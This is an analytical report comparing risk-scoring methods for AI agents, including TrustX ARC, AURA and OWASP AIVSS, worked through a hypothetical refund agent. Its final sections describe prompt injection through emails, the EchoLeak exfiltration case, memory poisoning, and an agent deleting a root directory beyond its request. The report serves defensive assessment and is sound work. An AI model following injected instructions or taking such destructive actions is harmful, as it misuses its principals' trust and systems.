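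One axis has six types of deployment. AT0 is "shadow AI", which employees use without the organisation's knowledge. AT1 is an assistant a vendor fully controls, AT2 is an AI platform that holds the organisation's data, and AT3 is an agent built on a low-code platform. AT4 is an agent that writes and executes code, and AT5 is a custom system the organisation built itself. The other axis has four levels of governance maturity. At Level 0, the organisation has no policies for agents and keeps few logs. Level 1 covers pilot projects without defined limits. Level 2 adds formal policies, a named owner and human involvement in high-impact decisions, and Level 3 adds continuous monitoring and a way to pause agents.

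Each combination is rated green, yellow or red. Green means that governance matches the deployment, yellow means that the people responsible may not see everything the agent does, and red means that the organisation shouldn't operate the agent in this way. If governance doesn't match the deployment, the organisation can invest in controls designed for agents, or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

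The grid usefully shows that the same agent may be acceptable in one company and not in another. Its types are a poor measure of danger, however, because some depend on what the agent can do and others on who built it. An agent the shop built itself is AT5 whether it pays refunds or only drafts replies. The same agent would be AT3 if it were built on a low-code platform. This weakens the advice to reduce permissions, since an in-house agent with fewer permissions stays in the same cell.

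### The twelve dimensions of TrustX ARC

TrustX ARC grades more properties than these methods do and has an explicit rule for converting the grades into a tier. The assessor first picks one of seven agent types and completes a checklist of basic properties, such as whether the agent has a goal and whether it adapts to feedback. The checklist doesn't affect the tier. The assessor then chooses one of the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including blast radius, which is how many people or systems a single failure can affect.

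| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | The specific task | A business function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained workflows | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or modifies content | Full authority to execute transactions |
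| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
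| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths |

Finally, the assessor ticks any additional risk factors, such as handling personal data or making credit decisions. These affect which controls the tool recommends but, again, not the tier.

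An agent is in Tier 1 if it scores 1 on every dimension and its average is below 1.5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is in Tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension or its autonomy level is L5. Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach, which is meant to stop a low average from hiding one serious property. A system of several agents takes the highest tier among them.

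Controls become more demanding with each tier. Tier 1 calls for documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds measures such as an emergency stop and limits on the model's behaviour. Tier 3 adds third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require board approval before deployment.

### Why the average never matters

Liu and colleagues justify the average as a way to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but it cannot affect the result. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, and any such score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. The highest score therefore decides the tier, unless L5 raises it.

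The autonomy levels L3 and L4 have no effect either. They are supposed to lift an agent on the border between Tiers 1 and 2 into Tier 2, but an agent at these levels does some things without a person, so it should already score at least 2 for autonomy.

The rule makes Tier 1 very hard to reach, because an agent must score 1 on all twelve dimensions. Each dimension has three possible scores, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, and only one gives Tier 1. Another 4,095, with at least one 2 and no 3, give Tier 2. The remaining 527,345, or 99.2%, give Tier 3 before the assessor considers L5. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, so the counts don't predict how many agents will end up in each tier. The rule also ignores how many dimensions have raised scores. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages 1.17 and lands in Tier 3, while an agent with twelve 2s averages 2 and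 lands in Tier 2.

The average would have a purpose if Tier 1 allowed a few 2s as long as the average stayed below 1.5. So would the lift for L3 and L4, which could catch an agent that has a low average but still acts on its own. Liu and colleagues may have intended something like this, but their worked examples follow the stricter version.

### The seven examples

Liu and colleagues apply the method to a typical agent of each type and stress that the scores are illustrative. They place autonomous agents, physical agents such as self-driving cars, tool-using agents and decision support systems in Tier 3, and transaction agents, knowledge assistants and coding assistants in Tier 2. None of the seven falls in Tier 1. The knowledge assistant only answers questions, but it is in Tier 2 because it remembers the current session and may read internal documents.

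The decision support system best illustrates the critical dimension approach. Its average score is 1.42, but some systems of this type handle regulated medical or financial data, so it scores 3 for data sensitivity and falls in Tier 3.

The totals and averages are correct, but the transaction agent's scores contradict the rubric. Liu and colleagues describe this type as executing purchases and payments, yet they score it 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory agents. Full authority to execute transactions is a 3 and would put the agent in Tier 3. The agent also keeps account history across sessions, which suggests a persistence score of 3, for long-term memory, but it gets a 2. They say that Tier 2 is arguably the lowest defensible rating for a customer-facing transaction agent and that additions would easily raise it, but on their own definitions the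 basic version already belongs in Tier 3.

Coding assistants have their own extension of the method because they produce executable code, have direct access to systems and are part of the supply chain of other software. The extension replaces the checklist of basic properties with a list of 20 capabilities, such as completing code or managing dependencies. It also replaces the general risk factors with 20 specific ones, including leaked credentials and hidden characters in configuration files that manipulate the assistant.

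The extension also distinguishes four deployment models and gives an expected tier for each. Autocomplete, which only suggests code, should be in Tier 1. An assistant that edits files with approval should be in Tier 2, and one that works alone for half an hour or more in Tier 2 or 3. An assistant connected to production, cloud or regulated systems should be in Tier 3. None of these additions affects the tier, which still depends on the twelve dimensions and the autonomy level. In the worked example, autocomplete scores 2 for persistence because it remembers the session, and 2 for data sensitivity because it may see confidential source code. This puts it in Tier 2, one tier higher than expected.

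Assessors can still use the deployment models to check their assumptions. An assessor might have placed the PocketOS agent in one of the middle two models because it was working in staging, but it found a token that put it in the fourth.

### The refund agent in TrustX ARC

The refund agent scores 3 on five dimensions because it executes transactions, reaches an outside payment provider, deals with the public, handles personal data that privacy law regulates, and can send data out by email. It scores 2 for autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence and reversibility, and 1 for the other three dimensions. The total is 26 and the average is 2.17. Any one of the five scores of 3 would put the agent in Tier 3, and so would its L5 autonomy.

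TrustX ARC grades autonomy twice, and the two grades can be inconsistent. Here the agent gets a 2 for autonomy but is also rated L5. The rubric gives a 2 if a person can intervene, which the staff can do by stopping the agent, but an L5 agent can also have an off switch. An assessor who thinks that nobody watches the log in real time would give a 3, which would make the grades consistent without changing the tier.

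The table shows what happens if the shop changes the agent.

| Version of the agent | Dimensions that score 3 | Level | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed, up to 200 euros per refund | Action authority, system reach, blast radius, data sensitivity, data egress | L5 | 2.17 | 3 |
| Limit lowered to 50 euros | The same five | L5 | 2.17 | 3 |
| An employee approves each refund | System reach, blast radius, data sensitivity, data egress | L4 | 2.08 | 3 |
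| Drafts replies only; staff send them and pay refunds | Data sensitivity | L1 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Drafts only, with personal details removed first | None | L1 | 1.25 | 2 |

Lowering the refund limit has no effect because the rubric contains no amounts. An assessor could argue that a 50-euro limit is less than "full" authority and score action authority as 2, but the other four dimensions would keep the agent in Tier 3. Requiring an employee to approve each refund lowers action authority to 2 and the level to L4, but the agent stays in Tier 3, even though approval would prevent many wrongful payments if the employee checked properly.

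The version that only drafts replies stays in Tier 3 because it reads customers' names and addresses. It would need the same tier of controls as the version that pays out money, including third-party validation. It moves to Tier 2 only if the shop also removes personal details before they reach the model, or if the assessor classifies names and addresses as merely confidential. The assessor's classification of the data therefore affects the tier more than whether the agent can make payments. To reach Tier 1, the drafting version would also have to work with only one system, keep no session memory and handle no confidential data.

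### Is the rule too strict?

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive and could discourage useful products. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large gains in clinical efficiency. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should make up for a single high-risk one. They add that developers who learn of a high-risk property early can build safeguards around it, and that products that ignore governance guidelines won't survive once those guidelines become law.

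The first part of this reply is a convincing argument against averaging, which AURA, for example, uses in its scores. The ability to pay out money doesn't become safer because the agent has no long-term memory. But the argument supports a warning for each high-risk property, not placing all agents with such a warning in the same tier. The claim about early safeguards is also weaker than it looks, because a developer can add a refund limit and an approval step, as Liu and colleagues hope, without lowering the agent's tier.

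A shop with several agents in Tier 3 would therefore need the individual scores to decide which to review first. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping these scores when using its method, because two systems with the same total can be risky for different reasons. The refund agent's scores show that requiring approval for each refund reduces the agent's authority over money but leaves personal data and outgoing email exposed. The shop would next restrict which orders the agent can look up or what its replies can contain.

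## How are numerical risk scores for agents calculated?

TrustX ARC puts the refund agent in the same tier whether it pays out money or only drafts replies. A numerical score should distinguish these cases. Two published methods calculate such scores, AURA for a single agent action (0 to 100) and AIVSS for a security flaw in an agent (0 to 10). Both start from judgements made by people or models, and the way they combine those judgements can affect the score as much as the judgements themselves.

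### How AURA scores an action

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes a method called Agent aUtonomy Risk Assessment. Developers can use it through a web interface to assess an agent before deployment, or build it into the agent as a software package so that the agent checks its own actions while it runs.

The method scores one agent action at a time, such as submitting a form. A language model first identifies the contexts that affect the action's risk, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user. It then proposes dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility, to add to a core set drawn from existing AI governance frameworks, and scores each combination of context and dimension from 0 to 1. People can correct the contexts, dimensions and scores. The method stores the results, so it reuses the scores when an action exactly matches an earlier one and rescores only part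 of a similar action.

The software combines the scores with these formulas, where s(c,d) is the score for dimension d in context c:

- **Raw score:** γ = Σ u(d) × [Σ p(c|d) × s(c,d)]. The inner sum runs over the contexts and the outer sum over the dimensions. The weight u(d) is the importance of a dimension, and p(c|d) is the importance of a context within that dimension. The context weights for each dimension add up to 1.
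- **Normalised score:** γ(norm) = 100 × γ / U, where U is the sum of the dimension weights.
- **Variance:** σ² = (1/U) × Σ w(c,d) × (s(c,d) − m)². Here m = γ/U is the average score, and w(c,d) is the combined weight u(d) × p(c|d).
- **Concentration coefficient:** C = 200 × σ.

The normalised score is therefore a weighted average expressed as a percentage. The coefficient measures how unevenly the risk is spread. It also runs from 0 to 100, because the standard deviation σ of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5.

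Satta Chiris and Mishra offer sample thresholds for turning the score into a decision. Below 30, the agent may go ahead without approval. From 30 to 60, the software applies safeguards that depend on where the risk lies, and at 60 or above it passes the decision to a person.

### One severe score among ten

Suppose an action has ten equally weighted dimensions and only one context, and scores 1.0 on one dimension and 0.1 on the other nine. Its normalised score is 100 × (1.0 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 19, which falls within the sample threshold for automatic approval. If the action were deleting a production database and the dimension at 1.0 were reversibility, the agent could proceed without asking anyone.

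The problem does show up in the variance, which is (0.81² + 9 × 0.09²) / 10 = 0.0729, giving a standard deviation of 0.27 and a concentration coefficient of 54. Satta Chiris and Mishra interpret a low score with high variance as a sign that one or two combinations dominate the risk, and recommend a targeted review of those outliers. Variance is also one of the signals that can trigger AURA's requests for human help.

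But they don't specify what counts as high variance, and the coefficient is optional. The sample thresholds use neither for scores below 30. Such a score therefore leads to automatic approval if a developer implements only the thresholds, but may lead to a review if the developer adds a variance check.

The coefficient is also an imperfect warning of concentrated risk. It reaches 100 when half the weight is on scores of 0 and half on scores of 1, even though that risk is hardly concentrated. The warning also weakens as an assessor adds low-risk dimensions. Adding ten dimensions scored at 0.1 to the example lowers the score from 19 to 14.5 and the coefficient from 54 to 39, although the severe risk has not changed.

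The choice of weights can hide a severe risk in the same way. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to those specific to the agent's field and 10% to those specific to the action. An action that scores 1.0 on every action-specific dimension and 0.2 on all the others would get 10 + 18 = 28. That is low enough for automatic approval, even though the action-specific risks may be the main reason to assess the action.

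Taking the highest score instead of the average would avoid this, and the example would then score 100. TrustX ARC's tier rule works in much the same way. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) applies the same idea to test results, grading an agent on the worst action it took. The scale starts at L0, for an agent that does only what the user asked. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents under attack, the scale showed that one defence had reduced the measured attack success rate to zero but still let through an action outside the agent's proper scope.

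Taking the maximum also loses information because, like TrustX ARC's tiers, it ignores how many scores are severe. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* partly corrects for this by giving its top grade, L6, to chains of actions that grow more severe, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record of the message.

A sensible compromise would be to keep AURA's average but escalate any action with a single score above a set limit. AURA lets developers write custom rules of this kind, so they could add the limit without changing the formula.

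### The sign-up agent

Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate the method with an agent that creates accounts on websites and fills in forms. The agent is about to submit personal data to an untrusted website for a user whose identity it has not verified. The action scores 0.58, with 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. The agent pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address, and requires an extra identity check before submitting the form.

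The formula gives scores from 0 to 100, so 0.58 must mean 58. A second set of thresholds in the paper uses the smaller scale, with a warning from 0.30 and a block from 0.60. A program that compared 0.58 with the first set's thresholds of 30 and 60 would wrongly approve the form automatically. The first set also passes high-risk actions to a person, while the second blocks them.

The reported variance is 0.07, which corresponds to a concentration coefficient of about 53. The coefficient is almost the same in the ten-dimension example, although the average there is only 19. Readers cannot recompute the 0.58 because Satta Chiris and Mishra do not print the weights or the scores for the other two dimensions, privacy and cascading impact.

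If any score of 0.60 or more went to a person in this case, the consent and autonomy scores would each trigger an escalation, whereas AURA's average leads only to a confirmation and an identity check. More escalations would also raise the risk that people approve requests without thinking, which Feng and colleagues warn about. Satta Chiris and Mishra say that their approach reduces unintended registrations and data leaks, but they report no measurements from the sign-up agent to show by how much.

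### CVSS, the starting point for AIVSS

AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. An assessor answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, and whether it requires an account or some action by another person. Other questions cover how badly the attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of other systems connected to it. In version 4.0, a calculator uses the answers to find a starting score in a table of 270 entries, as *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains, and lowers it if the flaw is less severe than the worst in its group. Experts set the scores in the table. The result runs from 0 to 10, with 4.0 to 6.9 rated Medium,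 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 or above Critical. For example, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports a score of 9.6 for a flaw in widely used software that connects agents to tools. The flaw allowed attackers to run code remotely.

CVSS works less well when the danger comes from instructions written in plain language. *SkillVetBench* (2026) rates skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. It gives data exposure a CVSS score of 1.84 and supply chain threats 2.30, both of which are Low. Its agent-specific ratings still mark these threats as suspicious because of what the instructions lead an agent to do.

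### How AIVSS adds the agent to the flaw

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to correct for this, on the assumption that a flaw becomes more dangerous in an agent that can act on it. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026, and no later version appears to have been released by early October.

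The assessor first finds the flaw's CVSS score, then scores ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The table below gives shortened versions of OWASP's definitions, OWASP's scores for a goal manipulation example, and one plausible set of scores for the refund agent.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | OWASP's example | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only where it is not critical | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.5 | 1 |
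| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Used for questions, not actions | Directly drives actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | None | Narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Reasons can't be traced | 1 | 0.5 |
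| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Fixed | Limited changes | Can take on other roles | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex networks of agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own instructions | Can change its tools or code | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | | **6.5** | **4.5** |

Two formulas turn these numbers into a score:

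- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default because hostile instructions in plain language are easy to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial safeguards, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

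In OWASP's goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts the aims of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and does little direct damage, so the CVSS score is 2.1. With a factor sum of 6.5, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Without safeguards, the AIVSS score is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1. The severity rating therefore rises from Low to High, mostly because of the agent. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory, before working on the flaw itself.

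A small difference in judgement can change the severity rating. If an assessor gave this assistant 0 for autonomy instead of 0.5, the score would be 6.7, which crosses the boundary into Medium. OWASP tells users to ignore small differences within a severity band but to act on those that cross a boundary.

The formula also tends to push scores towards the top of the scale. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of them are Critical. If an agent has a factor sum of 7.5, even a nearly harmless flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 scores 7.3 with the default settings. Seven of the ten examples have a sum at least that high. For agents like these, a High rating reflects the agent more than the flaw, so it gives a security team with many findings little help in choosing which to fix first.

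Part of the increase may come from counting an agent's tool access twice. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools when they rate impact in CVSS. Assessors then rate the breadth of those tools as one of the ten factors.

Safeguards lower scores more than the formula's design suggests. The mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, including the CVSS score, so the result can fall below the CVSS score even though OWASP calls that score the "baseline risk floor". With strong safeguards, the highest possible result is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so no flaw can rate above Medium. With partial safeguards, the limit is 8.3, so none can rate Critical. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work. Until then, an assessor's opinion of the safeguards can outweigh everything else in the calculation.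 In an example from the security company Spektion, a flaw rated 6.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 7.0 scores 7.2 with partial safeguards and would score 8.7 without them.

### The earlier formula averaged the two scores

Some descriptions of AIVSS give a different formula, AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × threat multiplier. Here AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the sum of the ten factors. The formula comes from OWASP's version 0.5 and was meant to give equal weight to the flaw and the agent. The two versions are easy to confuse because version 0.8 uses the name AARS for the uplift. Pignati's *Securing Your Agentic AI* lists the factors of version 0.8 but combines them with the old formula.

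Averaging the CVSS score with the agent's factor sum can understate severe flaws in simple agents. If a flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and the agent's factors add up to 2.0, the average is 5.9, or 5.7 with the default threat multiplier. This lowers the rating from Critical to Medium, although the flaw is no less severe in a limited agent. With the default multiplier, the factor sum would need to be at least 9.0 for the flaw to remain Critical.

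Version 0.8 avoids this because the uplift is never negative. The same flaw scores 9.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 9.84, which rounds to 9.8. The table compares the scores from both formulas with the higher of the two inputs, using the default multiplier of 0.97 and no safeguards.

| CVSS score | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
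| 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

Version 0.8 behaves much more like a maximum than an average. With a threat multiplier of 1, its result before safeguards is never below the higher of the two inputs. Unlike a simple maximum, it also rises when both inputs are substantial. This helps in the third row, where a moderately capable agent has a moderate flaw, but it is also why so many results are High or Critical.

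If the simple agent has strong safeguards, the mitigation factor lowers the score of its 9.8 flaw to 6.6, which is again Medium. Unlike the earlier reduction, this one depends on a claim about safeguards that someone can check.

The old formula is still in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, scores 48 threats with version 0.5 and rates eight as High. In one configuration, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 falls to 6.3. A factor sum of 4.0 would produce this result with the default multiplier, and with the same sum, the version 0.8 formula would give 9.3. The change of version would move the threat from Medium to Critical, so an AIVSS score means little unless the assessor names the version.

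Version 0.5 also contains arithmetic errors. The factor scores for its first example, tool misuse, add up to 7.0, but OWASP gives the total as 8.5 and the final score as 8.7. With the correct total, the final score would be 8.0. The totals for the next two examples are each half a point too high, and correcting the total for cascading failures lowers that risk's rating from High to Medium. OWASP says it adjusted the totals to match its ranking of the risks, which may explain the errors. The ten totals in version 0.8 are correct, and tool misuse now scores 9.9.

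### Scoring the refund agent

The shop could use AURA to score the action of paying a refund. The example below uses invented scores for five equally weighted dimensions in two contexts. The contexts differ only in whether the shop has verified that the email comes from the customer who placed the order.

| Dimension | Verified sender | Unverified sender |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 0.3 | 0.9 |
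| Autonomy | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Reversibility | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Transparency | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **AURA score** | **36** | **64** |

If the shop assesses the action once before deployment and gives both contexts equal weight, the score is 50 and the concentration coefficient is 59. Every refund then gets the same safeguards. If AURA runs inside the agent and scores each refund separately, refunds to verified customers get safeguards and the rest go to an employee. The second arrangement is better because it uses the employee's time where the risk is higher.

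AURA can also account for the amount of money involved, which had no effect on the agent's tier in TrustX ARC. If the shop lowers the refund limit to 50 euros and reduces the financial loss score for unverified senders from 0.9 to 0.4, the total falls from 64 to 54 and these refunds no longer need an employee. That change is justified only if 0.4 is a fair score, and AURA provides no scale in euros for judging this.

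AIVSS scores a specific flaw, and the obvious candidate here is that hidden instructions in an email can make the agent pay a wrongful refund. An attacker can do this over the internet without much difficulty, needs only an ordinary customer's order, and can alter payment records only within the 200-euro limit. If the assessor rates the order as low privilege and the damage as a low impact on integrity, the CVSS score is 5.3. OWASP chooses the same ratings for a flaw in an agent's logging and gets the same score.

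With a factor sum of 4.5, the uplift is 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.05 and the AIVSS score is 7.4, or High. A 50-euro limit wouldn't change the score, because the impact on integrity is already low and the tools already count as tightly limited.

Having an employee approve each refund lowers the score, but the amount depends on where the assessor records the approval. If the assessor lowers the autonomy factor only to 0.5, because replies still go out automatically, the score is 7.1 and remains High. If the assessor counts the approval as a partial safeguard instead, the score is 6.1, or Medium. Counting it in both places gives 5.9. OWASP's rubric mentions human approval under autonomy, so the first option seems closest to what OWASP intended, but the formula allows all three.

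The leaked payment key could get different scores depending on whether an assessor follows the rubric or OWASP's worked examples. A thief can use the key without the agent, so the agent's autonomy and use of language don't affect the attack. Under a literal reading of the rubric, the factors describe the agent, so their sum would still be 4.5. But the worked examples often count only the factors that matter to the attack. In the supply chain example, natural language gets 0 because the attack works through code. An assessor who follows the examples would set most factors to 0 for the leaked key and add very little to its CVSS score.

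The shop's software would pass one refund to an employee because of the AURA score of 64, while the developers would know from the AIVSS score of 7.4 that a flaw needs attention soon. An AURA assessment would not reveal the leaked key unless someone thought of it while scoring an action. AIVSS gives no score to an agent without a known flaw, even though the refund agent could still misread an honest email and pay the wrong amount.

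Neither score is a probability of harm. An AURA score is an average of judgements about how risky an action seems, so a score of 64 doesn't mean that 64% of such refunds will go wrong. In AIVSS, the threat multiplier reflects whether an exploit exists or is in use, but not how often anyone will try it on this shop or how often it will work. OWASP warns that equal differences in score do not represent equal differences in harm, and that users should not average the scores of several flaws.

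To estimate the risk in euros, the shop would need to know how many hostile emails it receives and how many of them succeed. If 20 arrived each month and one in ten led to a wrongful refund, the shop would lose at most 400 euros a month. It could count wrongful refunds in its payment records, but it would have to attack the agent in tests to find the success rate before deployment.

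## Which failure modes do the methods look for?

A tier or a score can only cover failures that somebody has thought of, so several organisations have published catalogues of how agents fail. Because security specialists wrote most of them, an assessor who relies on one will mostly look for failures caused by attackers.

### Who wrote the catalogues, and from what

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. It applied this to both existing agents and ones it expected to see. The taxonomy separates failures that are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from older ones that agents make worse, such as prompt injection.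 According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team had also worked with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020 on the threat matrix that became MITRE ATLAS.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of test attacks on deployed agents. They are supply chain compromise, goal hijacking, false claims of authority between agents, attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, contamination of a session's context, abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools, and disclosure of how an agent is built. The test attacks are better evidence than the interviews and threat modelling behind the first version, but the results are hard to check. Microsoft says the attacks falsified some of its earlier predictions but doesn't say which, and it describes frequencies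 as "high" or "very high" without giving counts.

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10, in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed over more than a year. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the entries as a response to real incidents and name an incident for six of the ten. The four without a named incident include both entries on failures between agents.

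The AIVSS document has its own list of ten core risks, which is easy to confuse with the Top 10. OWASP describes the Top 10 as largely based on the AIVSS list and provides a crosswalk between them, but the match is loose. Each Top 10 entry has one primary and two secondary counterparts in the AIVSS list, and two AIVSS risks, insecure interaction with critical systems and untraceability, are not the primary counterpart of any Top 10 entry.

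The order of the AIVSS list is also a poor guide to where an assessor should start. OWASP says it ranks the risks by severity, based on expert judgment, with tool misuse first, cascading failures third and goal manipulation tenth. But when OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they ranked access control violations first, goal manipulation in the top three and cascading failures near the bottom. The average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale, so the contributors did not see large differences between them.

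These catalogues are not independent of each other. Two leaders of Microsoft's red team sat on the Top 10's review board, Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document, and the AIVSS list draws on MAESTRO, a model of agent systems from the Cloud Security Alliance. If all of them include poisoned memory, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been compiled independently.

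MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers. The table lists the AIVSS risks that OWASP matches to each layer, and adds the parts of the refund agent that seem to belong there.

| MAESTRO layer | Part of the refund agent | Main AIVSS risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Goal manipulation, untraceability |
| 2. Data operations | Emails and session memory | Memory manipulation, supply chain |
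| 3. Agent frameworks | The code that plans steps and calls tools | Multi-agent exploitation, cascading failures |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers it runs on | Critical systems, access control |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log of its actions | Untraceability, cascading failures |
| 6. Security and compliance (across all layers) | Credentials and the refund limit | Impersonation, access control |
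| 7. Agent ecosystem | The payment provider | Tool misuse, supply chain |

Layers help an assessor decide where to look and notice a part that nobody has examined, such as the log. The assessor still has to work out what might go wrong there.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, instead classifies failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete or to check each other. None of these requires an attacker or a defect in any single agent. The refund agent works alone, but conflict becomes possible as soon as customers send their own agents to argue for refunds.

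### Four mechanisms

Goal hijacking begins with a prompt injection in text that the agent reads while working. Conventional software can stop such text from running as a command, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) argues that the boundary between data and commands collapses in an agent. If an email to the shop contains instructions, the model may take them for part of the job and adopt a new goal. The refund agent then plans and calls tools as usual. Nobody has altered its code or stolen a password, so the log shows an authorised agent making authorised calls.

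Through EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hostile email could lead the assistant to collect confidential documents and send them out without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft distinguishes goal hijacking from a full takeover of the agent because, in goal hijacking, the planted instructions look like part of a legitimate task. The agent may do the rest of its work normally, which makes the change harder to notice.

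Misuse of a permitted tool can start with an ordinary misunderstanding. In one of OWASP's scenarios, someone asks an agent to clear a cache (temporary copies of files), and the agent deletes the root directory, which contains everything else. Because the agent has permission to delete files, the system runs the command without requiring confirmation, and nobody can undo the deletion. A malware scan wouldn't flag the command, because it is valid. A hostile email could cause the same deletion, and limiting what the tool can delete would help in both cases.

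Memory poisoning causes damage in a later session than the attack. The agent reads planted text in one session and stores it as a fact or a preference. In a later session, it retrieves the text from its own memory, where nothing marks it as coming from an outside source, and acts on it. In OWASP's example, a remark that convenience matters more than security later leads an agent to release confidential data. In Microsoft's tests, the attacker needed only one successful injection, because the agent itself carried the instructions into later sessions.

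The refund agent forgets everything when a session ends, so it faces this problem only within a single session. Microsoft calls this version session context contamination, where something an attacker introduces early in a session biases the steps that follow. No single step looks wrong, so detecting the attack requires looking at the whole session, which most of the systems Microsoft tested could not do. If the shop let the agent remember customers between sessions to save them from repeating themselves, one email could affect many later refunds.

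A cascade requires at least two agents, one of which relies on the other's output. OWASP describes a logistics network in which an attacker makes the agent for a fully stocked warehouse report that a part has almost run out. A planning agent responds by ordering other warehouses to send their stock. Those warehouses then run short, even though every agent after the first worked correctly. The same thing can happen without an attacker if the warehouse agent generates a false stock figure, as language models sometimes do.

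Agents can also amplify a failure by retrying failed requests. In another scenario, corrupted data reaches agents that handle loans and fraud detection. They mistake the resulting errors for a temporary fault and keep retrying until they overload the core systems. OWASP distinguishes such cascades from supply chain problems, in which many agents inherit the same defective component. Checking components won't prevent a cascade, because agents built from sound parts can still pass on an error.

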